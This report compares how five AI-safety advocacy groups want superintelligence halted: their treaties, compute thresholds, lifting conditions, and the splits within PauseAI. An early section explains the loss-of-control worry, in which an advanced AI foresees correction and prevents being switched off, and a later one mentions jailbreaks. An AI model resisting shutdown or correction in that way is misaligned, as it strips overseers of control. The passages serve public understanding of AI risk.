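# Temporary or permanent: what PauseAI, StopAI, ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute want done about superintelligence

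## The five groups and the terms of the disagreement

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several large companies are trying, and since 2023 a small number of campaign and research groups have asked governments to stop them. Five of the best known are PauseAI, StopAI, ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). All five want governments to halt the work soon, but they disagree about whether anyone may ever resume it and, if so, after how long, on what evidence and on whose authority.

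### Training, AGI and superintelligence

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers ("weights") that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, computers run the network on enormous amounts of text, images or tasks and repeatedly make small changes to the weights to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. Engineers choose the data and the scoring, and they can measure what the finished system does. But they don't write the weights by hand, and they can read only part of the rules the network has learned.

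Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. A data-centre chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than three hundred years to finish it, and ten thousand such chips, working perfectly, would need about twelve days. Few organisations own that many chips, which is why campaigners and regulators like the idea of a compute threshold, a legal limit on the total FLOP that anyone may use to train a model.

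In its proposal to governments, StopAI sets a first limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what it believes OpenAI used for GPT-4, the company's 2023 model. It also admits the weakness of the tool. As programmers find more efficient methods, the same ability takes less computation, so a fixed limit lets through more and more capable systems unless somebody keeps lowering it. (FLOP per second, usually written FLOPS, is a different quantity, the speed of a machine. StopAI's proposal at one point compares a limit on the total with a computer's speed, which makes the limit hard to picture.)

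The Future of Life Institute (FLI) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds a person across most kinds of mental work (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Most parties to the dispute use a similar definition. Superintelligence, or ASI, is the step above AGI.

StopAI uses AGI to mean AI that is "generally more intelligent and economically productive than any one human across all domains", which is already superintelligence by FLI's definition. StopAI reserves the word superintelligence for AI that vastly outperforms all of human intelligence. So StopAI's call for a ban on AGI and FLI's call for a prohibition on superintelligence differ partly in wording. They also differ in substance, because StopAI would forbid any general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4, which falls well short of both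 StopAI's AGI and FLI's superintelligence.

### Why the groups fear losing control

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. If engineers get it slightly wrong, training could produce a system that pursues something close to what they meant but not the same. In ordinary software, someone would switch the program off and fix the bug. The groups worry that a system better than people at planning, persuasion and programming could foresee the correction and prevent it. It would have a reason to, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch you off. The stock illustration is philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and eliminates people along the way. The danger does not require malice or consciousness, as Guido Reichstadter, one of StopAI's founders, told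 Morgan (2026) in *Inside the AI resistance*.

An AI that can do AI research better than the best human researchers can design a better successor, which can then do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it happens, the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, leaving little time to notice a mistake. StopAI adds that the step could not be undone, since "there is no turning off a superintelligence".

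Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some worry more about people using AI for war or to spread disease than about the AI's own goals. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited AI scientist and a signatory of FLI's statement on superintelligence, names both misalignment and malicious use as dangers. But people outside the campaign groups share the concern about extinction. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), campaigners gathered outside Downing Street after a researcher at Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

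### Who the groups are

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The group is now a federation of national chapters that holds lawful street protests and gets voters to write to their representatives. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and PauseAI's current chief executive, Fournes, say that it has spent under $600,000 in three years across more than fifteen countries, and that it has thousands of volunteers and supporters. Its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people.

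PauseAI US is legally separate from the international organisation, PauseAI, and has its own leadership. Its founder and head, Holly Elmore, is an evolutionary biologist who used to work on wild animal welfare. The group lobbies members of Congress as well as protesting. Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI announced in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* that it no longer endorsed her leadership. Statements by "PauseAI" about its aims may therefore come from either of two organisations that are no longer on good terms.

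Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI in 2024 after splitting from PauseAI. They wanted to break the law peacefully, for instance by blocking doors, which PauseAI forbids. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. A StopAI press release from July 2025 also lists Derek Allen as a co-founder (StopAI, 2025). StopAI's members have blockaded OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times, and in August 2026 one of its organisers, Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail for locking the company's doors (IBTimes UK, *'Regain Your Humanity'*, 2026). The group is much smaller than PauseAI. It says it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025, and by April 2026 five co-leaders were running it.

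ControlAI advertises and briefs legislators instead of demonstrating. Andrea Miotti founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up led by Connor Leahy. That year it hired a blimp to fly over the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, its most notable achievement is a statement on AI's extinction risk that British MPs and Lords agreed to sign.

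MIRI is the oldest of the five and the only one that started as a research institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, under another name, and for most of two decades its staff worked on the mathematics of alignment. Its leaders came to believe that this research would not succeed in time and turned to public warnings and policy proposals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

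FLI is a think tank with more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. MIT professor Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and others founded it in 2014. It is best known for open letters signed by famous people. Its March 2023 letter called for a pause in AI development and gathered more than 1,000 signatures. That letter also gave PauseAI the idea for its name, and FLI has since become PauseAI's largest single funder.

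Da Rui and Fournes describe this as a division of labour. They borrow a scheme from Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, in which "reformers" write policy and brief politicians while "change agents" organise the voters who make it safe for politicians to act. They put ControlAI and MIRI among the reformers and PauseAI among the change agents. Their evidence is that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's stance at a conference there in February 2026 but asked for more public support. This evidence comes from one politician, and the people reporting it were raising money at the time. Still, the division of labour explains why a group that writes treaties and a group that campaigns in the street can regard each other as allies while holding different views of the end goal.

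### Four questions

Two familiar kinds of ban help to sort those views. The law keeps a new drug off the market until trials show that it is safe and that it works. This ban has no end date, but everybody knows what the company has to do to get it lifted. By contrast, the governments that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention promised never to make nerve gas under any circumstances, and the treaty contains no test that an improved nerve gas could pass.

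Put to either case, or to a proposal about AI, the same four questions bring out the difference:

1. What does the ban stop? A drug regulator holds back one compound and leaves the rest of the pharmacy open. A ban on AI could cover every general-purpose system, including chatbots already in use, or start at AGI, or apply only to superintelligence.
2. For how long? The answer might be six months, several decades, or for good.
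3. What would end it? This is the lifting condition. For the drug it is a successful trial. For nerve gas there is none.
4. Who decides that the condition is met? With drugs it is a public regulator and not the manufacturer. With AI it could be scientists, governments, voters or some new international body.

The answers to the second and third questions give the main terms. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt meant to end on a date or when a condition is met, like the suspension of a drug while a regulator looks into side effects. A conditional prohibition has no end date and stays in force until its conditions are met, like the ban on selling an untested drug. A permanent ban, like the one on nerve gas, has no conditions for lifting it. A law can combine these, as a 2026 US bill does with a permanent ban and a temporary pause.

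In practice people disagree about what to call these proposals. FLI's statement calls for "a prohibition". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed it, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is thinking of a rule like the one for new drugs, which can't be sold until they are shown to be safe. A critic who doubts that anyone could ever pass such a test will see the proposal as much closer to the permanent ban on nerve gas.

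The groups also disagree about a weakness in the comparison. A drug company can first test its product on a few dozen volunteers, so that a failure hurts few people, but such a limited test may not be possible with superintelligence. StopAI argues that no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe forever, so it wants AGI treated like a weapon. Bengio argues that scientists must first learn how to design systems that are incapable of harming people, which assumes that such systems are possible.

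Each group's end goal, the outcome it ultimately wants, fits on one line:

| Group | End goal |
| --- | --- |
| PauseAI | Pause the most advanced AI until people can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control |
| FLI | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and the public strongly supports it |
| ControlAI | Prohibit superintelligence for at least twenty years, then build it safely |
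| MIRI | Halt for decades, and raise human intelligence by biological or technical means first |
| StopAI | Ban AGI permanently |

### What a group asks for and what it wants

Any of these lines may differ from a group's public demand, which is the single measure it asks governments for now. Campaigners choose that demand partly because it is easy to explain. PauseAI demands a pause under a binding international treaty, but da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". Their goal is to prevent catastrophe, and they say they would back a better instrument if one turned up. They keep to one demand because they think a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies.

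A group may also demand more than it expects to get. PauseAI US asks for an international treaty too, but says that most of its good effect will probably come from making more moderate safety measures possible. StopAI still wants the permanent ban, but Morgan found that its organisers now talk about jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons as well as extinction, because too much doom drives people away.

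A shared demand is poor evidence of a shared end goal. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. But ControlAI wants a prohibition of at least twenty years, while the end goals of FLI and PauseAI include no minimum term.

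## PauseAI: pause until AI is provably safe and under democratic control

PauseAI wants governments to stop companies from training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build such systems safely and can keep them under democratic control. The proposal sets no end date, so in form it is a conditional prohibition, though the group calls it a pause. Since 2023 PauseAI has changed what the halt would cover and who could refuse to lift it, but every version of the proposal has kept both conditions.

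### A treaty, an agency and a threshold

In its proposal for a pause, dated 9 October, PauseAI (2024) said that individual countries should act at once, above all the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are. But it did not expect any country to hold back for long while others went ahead, so its plan centred on a treaty that national leaders would negotiate at a summit and every member of the United Nations would sign.

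The treaty would create an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the new agency's approval before a large training run and again before releasing the finished model. PauseAI suggested that this requirement might start at one billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, inside the network). That is a low threshold, since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion.

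The pause itself starts at a much higher line, above which the agency could approve training only with a guarantee that the system would be safe. A general-purpose model is above the line if any one of these is true:

- it has more than 10¹² (a trillion) parameters;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- people expect its capabilities to exceed those of GPT-4.

PauseAI would not pause narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images. StopAI's first limit is also 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two groups would initially stop much the same training runs. They disagree about whether any of those runs could ever restart.

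An inspector can count parameters and operations, but someone has to judge capability before the system exists. Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, thinks this is very hard. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he gave that as his reason for wanting a simple threshold. Still, the capability test would catch strong systems that more efficient training keeps under a fixed FLOP limit. In a 2023 essay, Barten and Meindertsma proposed instead that regulators keep adjusting the compute limit as methods improve.

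Meindertsma argued on Clearer Thinking that governments should stop training, not just block the release of dangerous models, because such a model is already a threat while it sits on a server. Somebody may steal the weights or leak them, as happened with Meta's Llama model, or something may go wrong inside the lab. Testers can also miss abilities, and some appear only later, when users connect the model to other software. He therefore regarded the pre-release tests that governments were then discussing as useful but insufficient.

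PauseAI would enforce the pause by monitoring hardware. According to its *Building the Pause Button*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia chips costing about $10,000 each, or $250 million in total, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could track chip sales and power use and visit data centres. PauseAI would also limit progress in chips and the publication of training methods, to prepare for when training becomes cheap. Its *Theory of Change* describes a second route to a pause, through the industry's dependence on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop, with or without a treaty.

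### Two conditions, and no way round the first

PauseAI would oppose a company's superintelligence even if the company could prove that the system would always obey its directors, and so was safe in the sense that it would never escape its owners. "A superintelligence is too powerful to be controlled by a single company or country," PauseAI wrote in 2024, and it wanted even safe AI to wait for "strong democratic control". The comparison with drugs fails here, because once trials show that a medicine is safe and works, the regulator doesn't go on to ask whether one firm should own it.

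PauseAI wrote in the same text that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and that "in that case, we should never allow training of such systems". The first condition would then never be met, and the pause would be permanent under its own terms.

A developer who can't guarantee safety gets no permit, whether alignment is impossible or only unsolved, so in practice nobody would have to prove that it is impossible. Regulators would have trouble telling which is the case. The clause therefore adds no new rule to the proposal, but it acknowledges and accepts that the pause could become permanent. On its values page, PauseAI makes the same commitment more broadly, saying that AI should be developed in a way that benefits humanity, "or not at all".

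The agency would also approve or refuse one training run at a time, as a drug regulator does with each new compound. The proposal includes no vote or other single decision to end the whole pause, although Meindertsma talks about "pressing play" as if there would be one.

### How the wording moved between 2023 and 2026

| Text | What developers may not train | What would end the halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
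| Essay by Barten and Meindertsma, 2023 | Any model likely to exceed GPT-4 | Regulators convinced; for the riskiest systems, alignment "decisively solved" and other problems addressed |
| Proposal, October 2024 | General systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Guaranteed safety, and democratic control |
| Proposal, February 2025 | "the most powerful general AI systems" | Guaranteed safety, and democratic control |
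| FAQ, April 2026 | "more powerful general AI systems" | "provably safe AI", and democratic control |

Otto Barten, who co-wrote the 2023 essay with Meindertsma, directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about threats to human survival. Their essay would have let regulators allow development past GPT-4 once they were convinced that a given model would not risk a takeover or runaway self-improvement. Only a system that did carry such a risk had to wait until researchers had "decisively solved" alignment. Later versions dropped this intermediate step, and by October 2024 the proposal required a guarantee of safety for every model above the threshold.

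PauseAI (2025) took GPT-4 out of the headline demand and added the word "temporary". It replaced the threshold of capabilities beyond GPT-4 with a score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The threshold hardly changed, because GPT-4 scored about 86 per cent when OpenAI released it, and the figures for parameters and FLOP stayed the same. The word "temporary" did not limit how long the halt could last, because PauseAI kept the clause about never training such systems if alignment proves unsolvable.

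PauseAI did change how it wanted to reach a treaty. By February 2025, governments had held three AI summits without agreeing on anything legally binding. PauseAI now asked for a new, faster kind of treaty process that no single country could veto and that had to involve both the United States and China.

A 2023 exam score is a strange limit in 2026, when models much cheaper than GPT-4 exceed it. Under the 2025 text, a company could not train a new general-purpose model as good as the ones its customers already use. Yet PauseAI's *FAQ*, as of April 2026, said that almost all existing AI and most future AI would remain legal. Both can be true if the ban applies only to new training runs and "most future AI" means narrow or fairly weak systems. Current chatbot users would probably not read the *FAQ* that way.

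In an older wording of its FAQ, PauseAI called for a ban on systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The April 2026 text refers to "more powerful general AI systems" without giving a comparison. If the comparison is still GPT-4, developers could make no new general model above the level of 2023. If it is today's systems, they could go on replacing current models with equally capable ones but could not exceed the current frontier. In *Building the Pause Button*, PauseAI explains that by a pause it means "an international ban on the creation of a superintelligent AI", a third reading that would leave developers far more room than the other two. The difference matters a good deal to an AI company, and probably also to a politician deciding whether to support a pause.

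The proposal changed again in 2026. A third-party database of AI sources quotes the version it dates to 5 April, in which PauseAI (2026) calls the agency the AI Safety Agency and lets a "sufficiently large coalition" of signatory countries veto the deployment of a superhuman AI, even if it were safe. The countries could object to the instructions the AI's operators gave it or to the values its makers had put into it.

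PauseAI has also been inconsistent about acting alone. In 2024 and 2025 it told individual countries to implement the measure immediately. In their 2026 essay, da Rui and Fournes write that the group asks for a binding international treaty and "never a unilateral pause", partly because they fear that a Western movement will be seen as helping China. But by late September, Fournes was telling supporters that every government could act within its own borders while pressing Washington to join.

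### What would count as proof

Meindertsma gave the strictest definition of the safety condition. He said on Clearer Thinking that a provably safe system is one that people can mathematically guarantee will not do very unsafe things, before it is released or even trained. By very unsafe things he meant pursuing its own objective when nobody can shut it down, or helping to make biological or cyber weapons.

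Greenberg immediately raised the second kind. A system that can find flaws in computer code is useful both to the people who wrote the code and to anyone who wants to break into it. The system cannot reliably distinguish between them, so it is hard to see how anyone could prove that it would only ever help the right one. Meindertsma agreed that this was a strong argument. He was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system, and said of the idea, "I don't even know exactly how to define it."

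Greenberg also pointed out that a flashlight isn't provably safe, since you can hit someone over the head with it. The condition therefore needs a threshold below which harm is acceptable. Meindertsma did not know where to set it. He said that perhaps the system should only have to be unable to escape human control, or perhaps it should have to be much safer than that. He would leave the specification to a group of mathematicians and AI safety experts.

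He was much surer that current systems fail. He called them provably not safe, because users have "jailbroken" almost every large language model that companies have released, using prompts to make it do things its makers forbade. This is fair, since one successful jailbreak is enough to show that a model breaks its rules. But no number of failed attempts can show that it never will, so if "provably" has its mathematical sense, test results could justify keeping the ban but never lifting it.

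PauseAI does not always use "provably" literally, or use it at all. Its FAQ uses the phrase "provably safe", its proposals require safety that somebody can guarantee, and in its *Theory of Change* the pause lasts "until we know how to do it safely". Engineers know how to build airliners safely, although nobody has a proof that no airliner will crash. A long and very good engineering record might therefore satisfy the *Theory of Change* wording, while "provably safe" might keep the pause in place forever. PauseAI treats all three wordings as the same condition.

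Greenberg suggested to Meindertsma that an AI company would find this frustrating because it would be stuck with no criterion for resuming. Meindertsma accepted that the proposal was "a bit vague" and that he could not define the conditions for resuming. He argued that a society that pauses too long can change its mind, but one that builds a superhuman intelligence too early probably can't. This is a reasonable argument for starting a pause without knowing how it will end, but it gives less support to the claim that the pause has a lifting condition, since nobody can meet a standard that hasn't been written.

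### Who would have control

The second condition, democratic control, has had less attention, though it may be harder to meet. On the podcast, Meindertsma described it as agreement about who gets to own the system and who gets to "turn their wishes into reality". He mentioned ControlAI's idea of a single international organisation with the sole right to build frontier models. He worried about putting so much power in one place, but he preferred such an organisation, under democratic control, to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

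In 2023 Barten and Meindertsma were more pessimistic. They wrote that what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants from a superintelligence may be completely different from what a textile worker in Bangladesh wants. They considered democracy the best method people have found for combining such wishes, but doubted that present national political systems could control a superintelligence, or that "any organisation or system would be up to the task". If they are right, requiring democratic control could make the pause permanent as easily as requiring provable safety, and could do so even if alignment were completely solved. PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 proposals include a clause on what to do if alignment is unsolvable, but none on what to do if AI can't be governed.

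The veto in the April 2026 version is the most concrete answer the group has given. Under it, no single country could deploy a superhuman system over the objections of a large part of the world, and the veto covers the instructions operators give the system as well as its safety. But governments would hold the veto, and many governments are not democratic. The sentence that creates the veto doesn't specify how large a coalition must be to use it. And because a veto can only block, it leaves open who writes the instructions.

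Another problem is that a veto before deployment gives countries only one decision. Voters control a government partly because they can vote it out a few years later, but if an AI system acts on values that nobody can change, the decision to deploy it is final. Democratic control in the usual sense would require people to be able to correct or switch off the system after deployment, so it depends on the safety condition too.

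Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, has a more modest standard for the treaty itself. In *Pause World*, Elmore suggests that a body like the United Nations would provide democratic oversight through the democratic powers and diplomacy with the others. Even a treaty between the United States and China alone would represent more of the world's people than the present race does. This is true, but it concerns who oversees the pause, and deciding who commands a superintelligence afterwards is a much larger question.

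### The pause as an instrument

Da Rui and Fournes treat the pause as a means, so they state its goal separately. They write that nobody should create a superintelligence "until or unless" people can keep it safe and "under control". By including "unless", they allow that this may never happen, as the 2024 proposal did.

The goal concerns superintelligence, while PauseAI's proposals would also halt much weaker systems, presumably to leave a margin for error. The goal also uses the phrase "under control" where the proposals use "under democratic control". Taken by itself, the goal would therefore permit a safe superintelligence in the hands of one government, and the proposals would not. Da Rui and Fournes do, however, object elsewhere in the essay to companies racing without democratic consent.

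Fournes goes further in his replies to critics of the essay, where he writes that the real product of PauseAI's work is a large body of voters who understand the danger. Those voters, he argues, would also help to pass other measures, such as an international agency or agreed red lines. He and da Rui still have several reasons, beyond simplicity, not to campaign for all of these measures.

Da Rui and Fournes favor a single demand partly because politicians judge a campaign less by the quality of its letters than by how many there are and whether they ask for the same thing. They rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress the powerful through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They also argue that a definite demand protects a movement against capture. If a movement has only a general worry about AI, a company or a party can offer it something harmless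 and claim to have answered it, which is harder when the movement has asked for one definite thing. In the discussion below the essay, PauseAI's side gives Occupy Wall Street as an example of people who shared a grievance but had no clear demand.

A single demand also unites people who want it for different reasons. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to the essay, guessed that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. According to da Rui and Fournes, people who came to the London march in February 2026 because of present-day harms had come to support a pause on their own by the end of it. These are impressions from people inside the movement, and nobody has compared PauseAI with a similar movement that made five demands. Fournes also favors the single demand because he thinks a pause is the right policy.

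PauseAI's short demands omit its conditions for ending the pause. In September 2026, when a burst of public alarm made Fournes think the moment had come, he asked supporters to press for a pause treaty between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping and for a treaty summit in Britain. He did not mention what would end the pause. On its joining page that March, PauseAI had demanded a pause on AGI development "until international safety agreements are established". Read literally, that pause would end once governments had signed a safety treaty, which is when the global pause begins in the group's own proposal.

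## Disagreement inside PauseAI about how far and how long

PauseAI's supporters differ about how long a pause would have to last but have seldom argued about it in public. Their open quarrels have mostly been about whether to break the law and how to treat people who work for AI companies. One ended with two activists founding StopAI, and another with PauseAI disowning the leadership of PauseAI US.

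### Breaking the law

On 13 May 2024, a week before the second global AI summit, PauseAI's supporters protested in thirteen countries and demanded a freeze on new frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported that about twenty of them gathered outside a government department in London, and that their complaints varied. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, spoke about how AI companies treat their workers and take other people's writing and art. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, said that demand for freelance work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT appeared, but she had come mainly because she feared what later models might do. Anthony Bailey accepted that AI could bring benefits, but thought that the systems people could most easily lose control of would also be the most profitable.

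According to Gordon, the protesters would let development continue if companies agreed to thorough safety tests. A company could agree to that quickly, whereas PauseAI's written proposal requires a guarantee of safety that nobody knows how to give. Gordon may have simplified the demand. But people with such different complaints would probably want the pause to end at different points. Bailey might accept an AI that passed every safety test, but Steele would still lose customers to it.

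In San Francisco, the argument that year was about tactics. On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US protested outside OpenAI's offices with Sam Kirchner, who organised protests under the name "No AGI" before he co-founded StopAI. PauseAI US did most of the organising, and everyone followed its rules. So PauseAI US was willing to work with someone whose slogan called for no AGI at all.

PauseAI US said in a public statement in November 2025 that the cooperation ended when Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to do things like chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. The statement followed the security scare described in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Morgan, who interviewed Reichstadter, reports that Reichstadter and Kirchner bonded over the direct action that PauseAI forbids. The two sides' accounts agree, so the split was almost certainly about tactics.

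Their end goals also differed in kind. In a 2024 StopAI press release quoted by WIRED, Kirchner argued that the general public would not find "stopping AGI development altogether" radical. He also said he would find life not worth living if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs. No proof of safety could answer that objection, because even a perfectly obedient AGI could replace scientists. PauseAI's conditions for ending the pause therefore could not have satisfied him, but there is no sign that Elmore expelled him for wanting a permanent ban.

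PauseAI US volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. At its protests, organisers check the signs and reject any with blood on them, and one volunteer makes sure that nobody blocks the pavement. The rules don't forbid hunger strikes. When Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025, and two other men did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London, PauseAI said it was not behind the strikes but had "a huge amount of respect" for people willing to do this. It admitted that it is hard to know which tactics work best.

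Two months later, StopAI said that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, and that he had made statements renouncing nonviolence. It expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with StopAI since StopAI's founding. The incident gave PauseAI a stronger reason to care how groups with similar names behaved.

### A deleted word and an open question

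The clearest sign of disagreement about duration is that PauseAI deleted the word "temporary" from a statement calling for a "temporary" pause, which it had asked its supporters to sign. It made the change in September 2025 because some people had objected that the word suggested a fairly quick solution to the safety problem. More than 700 people had already signed, and PauseAI offered to remove the name of anyone who disliked the change.

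PauseAI insisted that its position had not changed, "regardless of any individual's thoughts on the difficulty of the alignment problem". Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment in five years can therefore sign the same statement as someone who expects them never to solve it. This makes recruiting easier and explains why supporters rarely have to argue about duration. PauseAI reported an objection from people who thought the old wording was too optimistic, but mentioned none from people who wanted an end date for the pause.

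In *Pause World*, Elmore lists problems that people could work on during a pause. One is whether alignment is possible at all, or whether governments must keep AI "below a certain line forever". She also asks for a principled basis for that line, meaning a way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear and to test the prediction.

Elmore expects the pause itself to help answer this. She argues that the people who know the newest models best work for the industry or depend on it, and that academic journals publish so slowly that their articles usually concern models at least a year old, which is several generations in AI. If companies stopped releasing ever larger models, independent researchers could catch up and reach a scientific consensus. She therefore wants the question of permanence settled during the pause, which fits PauseAI's official view that training must never resume if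 alignment proves unsolvable. StopAI instead wants governments to decide at the start that the halt will be permanent.

Some of her other questions have little to do with whether AI obeys its makers. She asks how people would keep any power in society if nobody needed their labour, how much inequality a society can bear, and whether it is ethical to use an AI that may be sentient. Elmore doesn't make the answers a condition for ending the pause. If voters did, the pause could go on long after researchers had solved alignment, because no experiment settles how much inequality is acceptable.

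Elmore does not seem to have said in any later text whether she expects the line to be permanent. In a fundraising appeal, PauseAI US asks for a pause "until it can be done safely", which, like *Pause World*, leaves the question open.

No leader of PauseAI seems to have called publicly for a permanent ban regardless of the evidence. The closest statement is from a supporter who objected when Transformer described the protest groups as anti-AI in November 2025: "Pause AI is not anti-AI, we are anti-AGI." Taken literally, that would rule out even a safe AGI, but the supporter was rejecting a label and may have meant only AGI as companies are building it now.

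Another commenter answered Transformer by quoting PauseAI's FAQ, which describes most people in the group as techno-optimists by their own account. Many had been excited about what AI could do for humanity before they came to see it as a threat to human survival. They presumably want the pause to end one day. Many AI safety researchers outside PauseAI hold that view more firmly. Some are transhumanists, who hope technology will greatly extend human abilities, and others are longtermists, who care a great deal about the far future and think advanced AI could make it much better. Neither group wants humanity to give up AGI forever.

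### Supporters who simply dislike AI

In 2026 PauseAI's leaders decided to distance themselves from general hostility to AI. Da Rui and Fournes write that one way their movement could fail is if journalists and politicians come to see its members as Luddites. They would treat supporters calling themselves anti-technology as an early warning. They propose "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment" and a message focused on a solution. They think the movement could recover from a Luddite reputation, but only slowly.

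They also distrust potential allies. They write of the "occasionally violence-infused ethos of the anti-AI space" and refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence. National chapters must follow a common charter and code of conduct, and the central organisation can revoke their licence to use PauseAI's name.

Da Rui and Fournes present this as a matter of tactics, but it also involves the end goal. Someone who objects to a nearby data centre or to AI-generated art has no particular reason to want AI development to restart once it is safe. A movement full of such people would have trouble agreeing to lift a pause, and its leaders would have trouble persuading politicians that they intended the pause to be temporary.

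A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, says the danger of becoming "an anti-AI vehicle" is real because many people join for reasons other than the risk of extinction. When politicians or journalists bring up data centres, the Australian volunteers try to stick to the facts and return the conversation to extinction.

PauseAI still recruits people with other grievances. Its chapters have run a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses fear of unemployment to start a conversation about extinction. In February 2026 it organised a march in London together with groups concerned about present-day harms. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk at the march, but according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, other speakers did not. One of them, Rachael Kent, a lecturer who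 had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI.

PauseAI will march with people who have other complaints but won't adopt those complaints as its own message. Some sympathisers think even this is too narrow. In the online debate about PauseAI US in September 2026, one of them worried that a test of "are you against extinction or not" would drive away people who fear mass unemployment, surveillance or the concentration of power, and who might be powerful allies in getting a pause. Extinction is Elmore's own main fear, but she has also described a broad community that includes artists, actors, climate activists and diplomats, and she argues that a pause is a sensible response to all their worries. Even Fournes has pointed out that most Republican voters in the United States are anti-AI. A pause campaign that kept its distance from them would turn away many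 voters.

Other critics think PauseAI is already too hostile. In the discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, one complained about a protest at which people chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "sucks" and called the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic reckless. The critic called this juvenile and unlikely to build the bridges a campaign needs. The critic had first claimed that protesters called people evil, but conceded the point when another participant noticed that the video did not show this. The complaint is about manners and could apply whether the protesters wanted a six-month pause or a permanent ban.

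### The break with PauseAI US

PauseAI US was always more than a small branch of PauseAI. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for donations, Elmore put its 2025 budget at $440,000, with a staff of three, and hoped to raise $1 million for 2026, more than PauseAI had spent since its founding. Most outsiders, though, saw the two as one group.

That confusion became more damaging in April 2026, when somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. Goldman reported that the 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence, and Elmore pointed out that the server was separate from her group's channels. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of PauseAI and StopAI, said that Elmore never advocates violence but raises the stakes by talking about doom. Mauro Lubrano, who studies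 anti-technology extremism, warned against grouping people who campaign for a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

PauseAI answered the attack by arguing for civility. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* described an open, respectful community that acts in good faith. Its *Code of Conduct* also forbids name-calling and singling people out for ridicule.

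Elmore took a harsher position, writing on social media that "it's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." She thought it wrong even to have friends with a stake in disempowering humanity. She had also called for "Nuremberg" trials of AI company employees, including, according to her critics, those who work on safety. She expected the accused to say that building a superintelligence had broken no law, and replied that defendants at Nuremberg had said the same.

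Fournes announced PauseAI's break with Elmore in an email to supporters, and by 4 September 2026 people were arguing about it online. His main reason was that PauseAI criticises what people do but does not attack their character, which would conflict with its commitment to nonviolence. He added that the movement would not win "by vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". He also thought the AI safety community was starting to come round to a pause, and he wanted to make it easy for people to change their minds. These reasons concern conduct and, to some extent, tactics, not how long a pause should last, what it should cover or what should end it.

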